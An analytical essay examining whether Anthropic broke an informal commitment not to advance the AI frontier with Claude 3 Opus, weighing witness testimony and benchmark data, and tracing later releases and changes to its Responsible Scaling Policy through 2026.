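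However, the figure of 6 points a year is an average of two very different periods. In Epoch's data, the best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points in the 352 days between GPT-4 and Opus, then by 11.1 points in the 364 days between Opus and GPT-4.5. So conventional models also started improving much faster in the spring of 2024, before o1 existed.

*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion from a different measure. METR is a research group that estimates the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. The post puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Epoch places the acceleration in METR's data in October 2024. These dates are more than half a year apart, so neither analysis can show that a launch on 4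 March caused anything.

The apparent acceleration may also have an innocent explanation. GPT-4 was an unusually large step forward, and for a year no company, including OpenAI, improved on it by much. A trend line through the scores will therefore look flat during that year and steep afterwards. The steep part would have begun when other companies caught up, whichever got there first. Some of the acceleration could also come from developers training their models with popular tests in mind, which can raise scores on several measures at once.

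The time it takes to build a model is another reason to doubt that Claude 3 sped up the race much. OpenAI, Google and Meta must have started work on the models they released in April and May well before they saw Claude 3. Its launch could have changed when they released those models and how they priced them, but it could have changed what they built only in much later models. By then, Google's launches, OpenAI's own discoveries and Anthropic's later models could also have changed their plans.

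Several people told reporters that OpenAI had rushed ChatGPT. Similar evidence for 2024 would be an internal message that moved a launch date or shortened testing because of Claude 3. Without such evidence, the dates suggest at most that Claude 3 might have brought GPT-4o forward by a few weeks. The case that it led anyone to build a stronger model sooner is weak.

A slower effect would be harder to detect. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that since Opus passed GPT-4 on Epoch's index, the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. No later model has led for nearly as long as GPT-4 did. Several companies are now so close that each has to time its releases knowing a rival could pass it within weeks. Claude 3 was the first rival model to put OpenAI in that position, though Google was close enough that it might have done so within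 a few months anyway.

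## Was there a commitment? The testimony and Anthropic's replies

Claude 3 Opus was at most slightly better than the best public models of March 2024, so whether Anthropic broke a promise by releasing it depends on the promise's exact terms, which nobody has produced. Anthropic's published statements up to then did not rule out releasing the best model, and the people who say it had promised to hold back rely mainly on what its leaders and staff told them in private.

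Most of this testimony appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who fear dangerous AI, much of it in the comments under Chan's post, *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*. Many readers there felt they had a stake in the answer, since their community had given Anthropic money, staff and goodwill, partly because the company seemed more cautious than OpenAI.

### The witnesses

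The most prominent witness is Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic's first round. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a June 2024 forum post, Amodei gave him the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz's own message later disappeared, though one forum user recalled seeing it.

Moskovitz heard this from Amodei himself, but the quoted fragment is Moskovitz's summary of the conversation, with no date and none of Amodei's words. A commenter asked whether the two men had spoken before or after September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). If they spoke before, Anthropic could argue that the policy had replaced whatever Amodei said. If they spoke afterwards, Amodei was giving an investor an assurance that the company had just left out of its written rules. Either way, Moskovitz, as an early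 backer, had a reason to listen closely and little to gain from embarrassing the company.

Gwern, the pseudonymous writer who had commented on the OpenAI board crisis, came forward because Moskovitz had. He wrote that he and Amodei had discussed Anthropic's scaling policy at some length in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT appeared. He came away believing that Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but "only release access to second-best models". As he understood it, Anthropic would wait for another company to raise the level of public models and then catch up, so that it could stay relevant without contributing to races.

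This is the most detailed account, and the only one with a date. It fits what Anthropic was doing that autumn, when it was keeping a strong chatbot private. Gwern added that Claude 1 and Claude 2 had always seemed to match the policy, since even Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4. But he was writing more than sixteen months after the conversation, and he too described an impression. He had also just read that others shared it, which may have strengthened his memory of the parts that agreed with their accounts.

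The third named person is Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive and not the Singh who wrote about the 2022 Slack debate. In a second-hand account from 2025, Mikhail Samin reported that Nishad Singh had come away with the same impression as Moskovitz. FTX's founder led the April 2022 funding round, so the impression may date from around then, but Samin did not quote Singh or say when he formed it.

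The evidence about recruits and staff is broader but much harder to check. One critic of the launch wrote that many people, including some who worked at Anthropic, had expected the company to stay at least slightly behind the frontier. The critic had quoted Amodei's interviews, but later explained that the more representative evidence came from employees who agreed that this was the implication, and that it had seemed bad form to name them. Another participant wrote that Anthropic had made an explicit commitment to many people, and that several staff members now thought it no longer bound them. If they put it that way, they were conceding that a commitment had once existed, but none of them has said so publicly.

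A footnote in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes an employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, as saying that Anthropic wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)", and also mentions non-public sources. Hatfield-Dodds was describing an aim, and a company with that aim could still decide that a particular release would do little harm. The June 2024 post accordingly called restraint "definitely Anthropic's vibe around 2022" but not a hard public commitment.

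### Employees and others who remember no pledge

Evan Hubinger, who later headed Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, gave the fullest reply from inside the company. He wrote that when he tried to understand Anthropic's strategy before joining, he never thought it ruled out advancing the state of the art. The strategy seemed to him more amorphous, something like "think carefully about when to do releases" and advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. By 2024, he said, the RSP had made the strategy more definite, with Anthropic writing commitments to keep it from contributing to catastrophic risk, then scaling and deploying within them.

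Hubinger had been closely involved with the AI-safety community since before Anthropic existed and talked regularly with many of Anthropic's senior staff, but he had basically never heard of a pledge before Claude 3 launched. He could remember one exception, when somebody outside Anthropic asked him about a rumour from another outsider, and he said he had not heard it. Another forum member, newer to the community, had also learned of the supposed promise only after the launch and thought it sounded like an honest miscommunication.

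This is good evidence against the claim that everyone knew. It is weaker evidence about what Amodei told Moskovitz, because a chief executive can reassure an investor without his staff or their friends knowing. The evidence is also limited because Hubinger only joined Anthropic in 2023. A critic replied that a different Anthropic employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022, and privately sent Hubinger the employee's exact words. Hubinger answered that the information was not new to him and that the critic had described it inaccurately. He thought the employee meant general talk about careful releases, which he said had always been clearly distinct from a commitment.

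Other employees remembered something between the two positions. A forum user who raised Moskovitz's belief at a social event reported that some of them said there had never been an explicit commitment, though staying behind might have been "our de facto strategic priorities at the time", a couple of years earlier. Someone agreed it was odd that Moskovitz had thought otherwise. These employees confirmed the direction of the early strategy and denied only that it was binding, which puts them fairly close to Gwern.

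Some people defended Anthropic based on Claude 3's capabilities. One commenter wrote that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier, and that releasing a model comparable to OpenAI's year-old one seemed compatible with staying behind the frontier, since OpenAI would surely release a stronger model soon. After using Claude 3 instead of GPT-4 for a full day, the same commenter added that it was "advancing the frontier at least a little". The commenter had also said that Anthropic's actual statements were closer to staying *on* the frontier than behind it, but accepted that the company had benefited from the impression that it would stay behind.

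*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post defending the release, accepts that critics felt betrayed but argues that they took too narrow a view, because a second strong supplier would reduce what investors gave OpenAI. One reader objected that this did not address the main complaint, which was about honesty. The objection seems right, since a release can be good for the world and still break an assurance, and the people who received the assurance may reasonably care about both.

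### Whether Anthropic ever answered officially

Neither Anthropic nor Amodei appears to have published a direct answer. Critics asked for one within days of the launch, and the June 2024 post called it "quite disappointing" that the company still had not clarified its commitments. Hubinger and other employees who joined the discussions were speaking for themselves.

The closest thing to an official answer was a private reply, reported by a commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The commenter said they had explicitly asked Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been "noticeably beyond the state of the art" when it was released.

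The participant did not say who at Anthropic had answered, and nobody has published the exchange. If the report is accurate, it establishes the company's position by mid-2024, but not whether Anthropic had a different policy in 2022. It also weakens the defence that Opus barely passed GPT-4, because Anthropic apparently disagreed.

Hubinger and others said Anthropic had made its intentions clear in the RSP. The policy is clear about safeguards, but a company could follow it and also commit to not advancing the frontier. One critic had read it as a promise to scale responsibly while staying at or behind the frontier, and nothing in the text contradicted that reading. Anthropic would have had to mention the earlier understanding to replace it. Gwern took some of the blame, concluding that he should have read the RSP more carefully. When asked whether he would keep sharing ideas with Anthropic,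 he said he would probably pause for a while and see how things worked out.

### Four versions of the pledge

People disagree partly because they use the word "commitment" for different promises. After the launch, a LessWrong poll had people vote separately on whether staff had promised not to "meaningfully advance" the frontier with a product launch and whether they had promised not to advance it at all.

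| Version | Who supports it | Did Claude 3 Opus break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never release the best public model | Unnamed staff and recruits, as others report them; no named first-hand witness | Yes, by Anthropic's own description of Opus; unclear from independent tests |
| Never "meaningfully" advance the frontier with a launch | Moskovitz, from Amodei; Nishad Singh, as Samin reports | Probably not, because any lead was small; its GPQA score is the best argument that it did |
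| Build at the frontier, release only second-best models and let others go first | Gwern, from Amodei | Yes, if Opus was the best public model for even a few weeks; no, if GPT-4 Turbo was still better |
| Think carefully about each release | Hubinger; other employees describe a stronger preference for restraint | No |

The version with the best-known witness is therefore among the hardest to break, because "meaningfully" has no agreed threshold. One commenter on the June 2024 post could easily imagine Anthropic believing that it was keeping such a commitment because it was only nudging the public state of the art, and that a real breach would take a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But if each launch raised the best score on Epoch's index by one point, fifteen launches would add up to about a year of progress at the recent rate, even though no single launch would have been a meaningful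 advance. A promise of this kind restrains a company only if somebody also tracks the total progress across launches.

Gwern's version is easier to break but harder to test, because people disagree about which model is best. It also restricts training the least, since it would have let Anthropic build a model far ahead of everyone else's as long as customers never used it.

Thinking carefully about each release is good management. Almost any launch meets that standard, and outsiders cannot tell whether the thinking took place. If Amodei meant only this, Moskovitz and Gwern both misunderstood him badly, but if he meant either of the stronger things they describe, Hubinger's version leaves out most of what he said.

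### Over-reading, vagueness, a changed mind or deceit

The forum user who had talked with employees at the social event later listed the main explanations. Moskovitz and Gwern might have read too much into what Amodei said. Amodei might have communicated poorly, changed his mind, or deliberately chosen phrases that reassured a major backer without binding the company. He might have lied to both men, or confused himself. The user thought even innocent confusion would be serious, since Amodei was raising huge sums to build something dangerous. To the user, how far to trust Amodei's other reassurances mattered more than which explanation was true.

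One argument is that people read too much into Anthropic's statements. One commenter said members of the LessWrong community tend to take statements about the future as much firmer than the speaker intends, then get very upset when plans change. Another thought Anthropic had communicated fairly clearly and the community had engaged in wishful thinking. Anthropic's line about not wishing to advance the rate of progress, which somebody turned into a critical song, expresses a motive, and people often act against one motive when others outweigh it.

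We also hear mainly from listeners who thought they had been given a promise. Say Amodei discussed strategy with 20 people, and each had a one-in-ten chance of hearing a commitment that he had not made. The chance that at least two of them would do so is

1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.61

With only five such conversations, it falls to about 8%. The numbers are invented, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people he talked to. But two witnesses are much less striking if he talked to dozens.

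However, the calculation assumes the mistakes were independent, and one commenter gave good reasons to doubt that. Moskovitz and Gwern, who are very different people, came away with much the same impression. Others got it from other employees over several years, and it always helped Anthropic. If many listeners make the same mistake, the most likely cause is what they heard.

That makes it more plausible that Amodei spoke vaguely than that his listeners only read too much into his words. In a March 2022 interview, he had spoken only of what he thought Anthropic should do. In mid-2023 he told Patel that Anthropic had been relatively responsible because it had not caused the acceleration around ChatGPT. "We weren't the ones who did that," he said. Once the ecosystem had changed, Anthropic did a lot of things to stay on the frontier. If he spoke like this over dinner, a sympathetic investor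 could easily have come away believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier.

The same remarks also fit a change of mind. One commenter guessed that Anthropic had intended until mid-2022 to stay at the frontier without pushing it much further, and that this changed in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps because of ChatGPT. Gwern's conversation took place just before that, so his account may have been correct in October 2022 and out of date by Christmas. The employees' memory of a priority from "a couple years ago" also fits this explanation. If Amodei changed his mind, the complaint against him is that he did not inform the people he had told about the old plan.

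The evidence that Anthropic was deliberately ambiguous is circumstantial. The critic who had quoted Amodei's interviews suspected, "perhaps cynically", that the vagueness was intentional. The critic found it implausible that Anthropic did not know what people believed, yet it never corrected them, and the belief probably helped it hire engineers who cared about safety. Another commenter saw no evidence that Anthropic had deliberately cultivated the belief or gained much from it. Both could be describing the same events, because a company can benefit from a false impression without having planned it. Internal messages from 2022 and 2023 about what to tell investors and recruits would help settle the question, but none are public.

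The harshest charge came from a commenter who argued that if Amodei told investors he hoped for a lead nobody could overcome, as the 2023 fundraising deck suggested, and told Moskovitz that Anthropic would avoid any meaningful lead, he must have lied to one of them. Gwern, who had the most reason to feel misled, disagreed. He thought the deck was compatible with Anthropic staying second, because the best models might become a stable market with two suppliers. A newcomer would have to spend perhaps $10 billion to compete, and the two incumbents could then cut prices or release improvements they had been holding back, as Intel and AMD could against new chipmakers.

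The critic still doubted that investors would fund a company that aimed for second place. Another participant, apparently referring to OpenAI, replied that a start-up had already raised tens of billions after telling investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". That shows such a pitch was possible, but not that Anthropic made it.

Anthropic may have spoken vaguely about a sincere preference, then changed its mind after ChatGPT without announcing it. That would explain most of the testimony without assuming that any witness is lying, though Anthropic would still be responsible for what people went on believing. The public evidence would look much the same if the ambiguity had been deliberate, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

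### Samin's 2025 compilation

Mikhail Samin's *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* (2025) is the longest case against the company and the source of the "second-best" allegation in the Effective Altruism Forum post mentioned earlier. Samin argued that Anthropic's leaders had broken or quietly dropped several safety commitments, and he asked its staff to press for stronger governance or reconsider working there. He also claimed that the leaders had promised restraint in advancing the frontier to many people, including prospective employees and philanthropic investors, some of whom now thought that Amodei had defected.

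His new evidence on this point was Nishad Singh's impression. For much of the rest he relied on the same quotations from Moskovitz and Gwern, and he conceded in a footnote that it is unclear whether Gwern understood Amodei's words as a commitment at all. To protect his sources, he did not disclose them for most of his previously unreported claims, though he had seen documents supporting some of those claims.

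The compilation is more useful for comparison, because some of Samin's other examples involve written documents. The 2023 RSP included a promise to plan the company's finances around a possible pause in training. According to Samin, Anthropic later removed this promise without announcing it or including it in the list of changes. If so, Anthropic was able to drop a written promise quietly, and a spoken one would have been easier to drop.

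Another example concerns severance agreements that barred departing employees from criticising Anthropic. After Oliver Habryka drew attention to them in July 2024, the co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company was removing such terms and would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signatories could mention them. Habryka called this claim of unclear wording a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of plainly forbade signatories from mentioning them. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, said that his had been very explicit on this point. McCandlish may have been thinking of other agreements. People also offer roughly the same explanation for the frontier pledge, that it was unclear, but in the case of the severance agreements a signatory who had read the text disputed it.

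Samin also argued that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, their views should have changed in various directions, but they always changed towards those of an ordinary, less responsible AI company. This pattern is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. After ChatGPT, commercial conditions all moved towards larger models and fiercer competition, so an honest person who updated on them might also have moved steadily in one direction. The argument is stronger where a change had no plausible cause except convenience.

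Readers were divided over the post. One called it one of the most persuasive posts they had read on LessWrong, and compared Anthropic with OpenAI, which had also won the community's support before disappointing it. Another thought it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were coordinating to deceive their own staff. Samin himself thought other frontier companies were worse.

A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* pointed out that people who publicly criticise an organisation tend to be more combative and suspicious than the facts warrant. A dishonest organisation can respond by focusing on their excesses, but an honest one will probably do the same. The commenter suspected that the frontier pledge had grown in retelling, but still found Anthropic's communication "surprisingly unclear" on such an important point. Retelling is a good explanation for rumours among recruits,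 but not for the accounts of Moskovitz and Gwern, who both spoke to Amodei directly.

### What a company owes people who relied on an impression

Because they believed the pledge, Moskovitz invested money, some recruits probably took jobs, and Gwern shared ideas. Once they learned that Anthropic felt free to lead the AI frontier, Gwern could immediately stop sharing them and an employee could resign, but an early investor could not easily get the money back or undo what it had paid for.

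One latecomer to the argument thought it was a mistake to believe the promise, because almost no commercial organisation of more than a few people could keep one like it. A critic of Anthropic had also expected the company to break it, but pointed out that Anthropic was founded before the boom that followed ChatGPT, when it seemed possible that commercial pressure would stay manageable. Experienced investors also know that start-ups change their plans, so it is unreasonable to expect a plan from 2022 to last for ever, but people can still reasonably expect to hear when it has changed.

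Anthropic's duty to tell people that the pledge had lapsed is much easier to defend than a duty to keep it. Keeping the pledge for years might have meant losing its place among the leading companies, and if the pledge was meant to avoid starting a race, it lost much of its purpose once ChatGPT had started one. A company that must choose between a promise and its survival faces a real dilemma, but Anthropic had no comparable reason for silence, since telling people would have taken a few emails and lost it some goodwill. Moskovitz was still describing a commitment after the launch, so apparently nobody had told him that it no longer applied.

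The duty also depends on what the company knew. One forum user distinguished between staff who spread the misconception, staff who knew about it and let it stand, and staff who never noticed it. Before Claude 3, Anthropic could plausibly claim not to have noticed, but after the release it could not, because its own employees were answering questions about the pledge in public. The case against its silence from March 2024 onward therefore does not depend on what Amodei said or intended in 2022.

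Anthropic could have issued a public correction without admitting that it had broken a promise. One commenter wrote that a responsible laboratory would have acknowledged the confusion and apologised, or said that it had meant to hold back and explained what had changed its mind. Another would have accepted a blunt warning that no spoken assurance from anyone at Anthropic, including the chief executive, was binding unless it appeared in writing on the company's website. That warning would have been uncomfortable to publish, but outsiders have since had to assume roughly the same thing.

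The commenter who blamed over-reading did not fault Anthropic for staying quiet, given how adversarially people treated what it did publish. This is partly fair, because companies that expect attacks say less. But Anthropic was asking the public to trust its judgement about a technology it considers potentially catastrophic, and its critics argued that anger about a decision is a reason to explain the decision. A private note to Moskovitz also would not have exposed the company to hostile readers.

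Some forum users proposed that future promises be treated as carrying a penalty for breaking them. Breaking a contract costs money, and breaking an informal assurance damages reputation. On this view, people who feel misled are right to complain, because otherwise breaking an informal assurance would carry no penalty. One user suggested a middle category, in which a company says that it will follow a policy until it changes it and will clearly inform everyone when it does. Amodei could have given Moskovitz that assurance in 2022 at very little risk, since Anthropic could still have released Claude 3 Opus if it first said that the policy had changed.

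### Whether a boastful launch can break the pledge

Anthropic's launch announcement claimed that Opus led the frontier. A critic commenting on *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* argued that Anthropic had misled customers if Opus did not outperform its peers, and had misled the people who expected it to hold back if Opus did.

The dilemma is too simple, because a model can lead in some respects and trail in others, as Opus did. The point about marketing still holds, though. Rivals respond to what they think a competitor has, and so do the investors and managers who set their budgets. If Anthropic's restraint was meant to prevent a race, an exaggerated launch could cause some of the same harm as a real advance. One reviewer of Claude 3 wrote that a company that does not want to cause a race should probably avoid triggering headlines about beating OpenAI. The announcement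 conflicts more clearly with Amodei's opposition to hype in the 2022 interview than with any of the alleged pledges.

Forum users disagreed about how much weight to give marketing. One thought that marketing departments often say things that leaders and technical staff disagree with, and that a basically honest company can exaggerate its product the way everyone else does. Another answered that a company could escape almost any commitment if its public statements couldn't be used as evidence. This user thought critics had to object no later than when the company publicly claimed to have done what it had promised not to do, and pointed out that Anthropic had kept running advertisements calling Claude 3 the smartest model on the market.

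If Opus was no better than GPT-4 Turbo, advertising it as better did not literally break a promise not to advance the frontier. Engineers at rival companies could also test Opus themselves, so the advertising probably influenced them less than it influenced journalists and investors.

It is better evidence of whether Anthropic thought it was bound by a promise. The company reportedly told the person who asked that it believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art. If it believed that in March 2024, it released the model expecting to do something very close to what Moskovitz thought it had ruled out. Even if the company was wrong about the model, releasing it with that belief would show how much such a limit mattered to it.

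## Anthropic's open aim to lead, June 2024 to February 2026

Anthropic never announced that it had stopped holding back at the frontier. It released stronger models, advertised them as the best available, and followed a safety policy with no rule against leading. By early 2026 the dispute had largely shifted to a separate promise to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

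Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, 108 days after Claude 3 Opus. It wrote in the launch post that the model "raises the industry bar for intelligence" and outperformed competitors' models on a wide range of tests. Anthropic claimed to have beaten GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched only a month before. Goldman (2024), in *Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI heats up*, took the timing as a sign of how fast the top companies were competing.

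Anthropic had better support for this claim than for the one it made about Opus. On launch day, Willison wrote on his blog that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably the best language model available. The model scores 130 on Epoch's index, against 128.8 for the first GPT-4o, a lead equal to four or five weeks of progress at the recent rate. The first of the rival releases compared earlier to pass it was OpenAI's o1-preview, 84 days later.

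The model also ran twice as fast as Opus at a fifth of the price, and its input tokens cost less than GPT-4o's ($3 per million against $5). If a launch pushes rivals to move faster by threatening their revenue, this one probably pushed them more than Claude 3 did.

Anthropic added that it aimed to improve the trade-off between intelligence, speed and cost substantially "every few months". A company with that aim is not trying to trail its rivals, though a faster one may still stay ahead. Anthropic's testers rated the model ASL-2, so it needed no new safeguards under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

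The launch revived the complaint about the frontier commitment. The critic who quoted Moskovitz in a June 2024 forum post conceded that Anthropic might reasonably not consider itself bound by the commitment, but also criticised the company's testing. Anthropic had given Britain's AI Safety Institute a near-final version before the launch. The critic inferred that the institute could not switch off the model's refusals, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

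### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6

The Decoder counted 17 changes of lead on Epoch's index after Claude 3 Opus. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), o1 stayed on top the longest during that period, for a little over three months, compared with a year for GPT-4.

Anthropic took the lead less often than its advertising might suggest. The scores below come mostly from a table published by Epoch AI.

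| Anthropic release | Date | Score | Leading rival at the time | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | GPT-4o, 128.8 | 1.2 points ahead |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 | o1 | Less than a point behind |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 143.1 | o3, 147.1 | 4.0 behind |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 146.9 | GPT-5, 150.0 | About 3 behind |
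| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.4 | 3.8 behind |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.9 | 0.3 behind |

At a rate of 15 points a year, Opus 4's score was about three months behind o3's. Opus 4.6 scored higher than any earlier model, but OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day. The two models' confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the index cannot show which was better.

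The index averages many skills, and Anthropic competed hardest on a few. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it reported that the model solved 64% of the problems in its internal coding test, compared with 38% for Opus. In October 2024 it released an early agent that could operate a computer's web browser. So a programmer could reasonably have thought Anthropic led even while it trailed on Epoch's index. Nobody who describes the alleged frontier commitment has specified which skills it covered.

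For most of 2025, Anthropic's models were consistent with the pledge as Gwern remembered it, which was to release only second-best models. But by then the company was advertising its models as industry-leading and promising regular improvements, so its position that year is not good evidence of restraint.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's argument for competing at the frontier has four premises. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does. Companies imitate successful competitors, partly because customers, recruits and governments come to expect what the best firms do. Some safety measures make a real difference and are still cheap enough for a company that adopts them to succeed. The improvement in rivals' behaviour outweighs the speed that another strong competitor adds to the race.

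Being at the frontier matters to this argument because competitors can dismiss the caution of a company whose products don't sell, and because some safeguards make sense only for a model strong enough to need them. Amodei told TIME that Anthropic was not claiming to be the good guys but wanted to pull the industry in a direction where everyone could be. It would do this first through voluntary commitments that rivals would feel pressure to match, and eventually through regulation. Anthropic describes the RSP in its Transparency Hub as both an internal guide and a model for industry-wide safety standards.

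The best evidence for the argument is that other leading companies adopted scaling policies after Anthropic published the first one in 2023. But Anthropic did not develop the idea alone. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to design and promote such policies, and some rivals might have adopted one because METR proposed it, even without Anthropic's example. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its RSP. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that the original hopes were to push companies to work urgently on safety, to test practices that regulators might later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

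Karnofsky thinks the policies have had some influence on legislation, since many of the most promising AI bills require something like an RSP. He does not think lawmakers have come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his experience, they are much more willing to require what companies already do, which supports the case for setting an example. It also means a practice too burdensome for any company to adopt voluntarily is unlikely to become law this way.

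The argument could fail if rivals copy the documents without adopting the caution behind them. In April 2025, more than a year after scaling policies began to spread, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety testing from months to days. Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report for its flagship model. Garrison Lovely cited both cases that May in an article about Anthropic's own commitments. He also quoted a senior safety researcher at a leading company, who had told him in 2024 that voluntary rules work until companies get close to human-level AI and competitive pressure takes over.

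It is also unclear whether Anthropic has to lead. Scaling policies began to spread while Claude 2 trailed GPT-4, and Anthropic introduced its strictest safeguards up to that point with Opus 4, which trailed o3. A commercially successful company near the frontier can probably set most of the same examples as the leader.

### The accelerationist critique

In a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic from the AI-safety community rejected Anthropic's whole strategy, writing that its leading researchers "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists". The critic mostly cited what they did before any Claude model existed. At OpenAI they had scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published papers that showed competitors how to do the same, and then they founded another company that competed on capabilities. The critic argued that these steps shortened the time available so much that no later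 safety work could make up for it.

The critic objected that Amodei's plan to scale fast and release late had relied on OpenAI's leaders to hold the models back, who did not hold GPT-3 back for long. Some people at OpenAI also defended fast scaling as a way to avoid a hardware overhang. That happens when developers build small models while chips keep improving, so somebody may later scale up suddenly and leave little time to adapt. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind Claude and later became an Anthropic trustee, judged in hindsight that this effect was real. He guessed that it outweighed all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed.

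The critic answered that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more of them, so scaling early increases the hardware available later. A reckless company could also use the overhang argument to justify any speed. The point about supply is sound, but it does not refute Christiano because the critic did not estimate how much hardware early scaling added.

The critic guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's group removed most of the obstacles. This guess is hard to check. The essay relies on Hao's book, and in the passages it quotes, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also backed a very large GPT-3 for their own reasons. OpenAI might have scaled up without Amodei, though perhaps more slowly. The critic also said the essay was not a balanced analysis.

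The critic was milder about Anthropic's own releases, writing that none up to 2025 had been a major advance on the state of the art. One could therefore argue, the critic wrote, that Anthropic had kept its original commitments, either deliberately or because it had nothing much better to release. The critic objected to the direction of Anthropic's work, towards models that write code by themselves and act on the internet. A reader could accept much of the accelerationist critique and still conclude that Anthropic had not broken the frontier commitment.

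### The safeguards dispute over Claude Opus 4

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, which no earlier model had required. Its tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for requiring these safeguards, but it could not rule this out, so it called them precautionary. The safeguards included AI systems that monitor conversations for weapons-related content, payments to people who find ways around the safeguards, and stronger security against theft of the model.

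On the day of the launch, Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of abandoning its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would recognise the next level of danger in advance. Lovely wrote that the current RSP contained no definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also disputed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, pointing to the board's role in approving changes.

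An Anthropic employee went further on a forum and called the claim false. The RSP specified two ASL-4 thresholds, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN-4) and one for automating AI research (AI R&D-4), and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both before release. Lovely added the thresholds to his article but maintained that the 2023 promise went beyond thresholds, because Anthropic had also promised to specify, before training an ASL-3 model, the tests that would warn of ASL-4.

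The employee was right about the thresholds, and Lovely was right that Anthropic had dropped part of the promise. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records that in March 2025, before the launch, the company gave up its commitment to define the next level's evaluations, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels. Lovely found that the main version history did not flag this, though a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. Many readers of the 2023 promise would therefore not have noticed the change.

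Lovely later agreed with a commenter that another change was more serious. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already didn't require Anthropic to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The change also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that novices were much more likely to get dangerous help by jailbreaking the public model than from a stolen copy, and that few employees could steal one.

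Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it meant preventing even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the model, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. The narrower standard may well have been sensible, but Anthropic adopted it just before having to meet it, when a company has the strongest reason to prefer an easier test.

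### RSP version 3 and the end of the promise to pause alone

Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

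Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that some of these industry-wide recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy. Instead of promising to pause, Anthropic now promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also aims to have independent experts review the reports.

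Jared Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He described the change as a renewed commitment to safety, arguing that the world is no safer if one company stops while the rest continue at full speed. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators' help.

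Karnofsky gave more detailed reasons. People generally understood ASL-4 to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach that level within two years. He saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing, possibly for years. The old policy also gave everyone a strong incentive to find that a model had not crossed the line, because Anthropic would have to stop alone if its testers found that it had. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure.

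He also thought a lone pause would persuade few people, because a company can lose the ability to show that its model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. He gave the example of Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. Nine months after introducing them, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argued that a company that paused amid such uncertainty would mostly look as though it were crying wolf.

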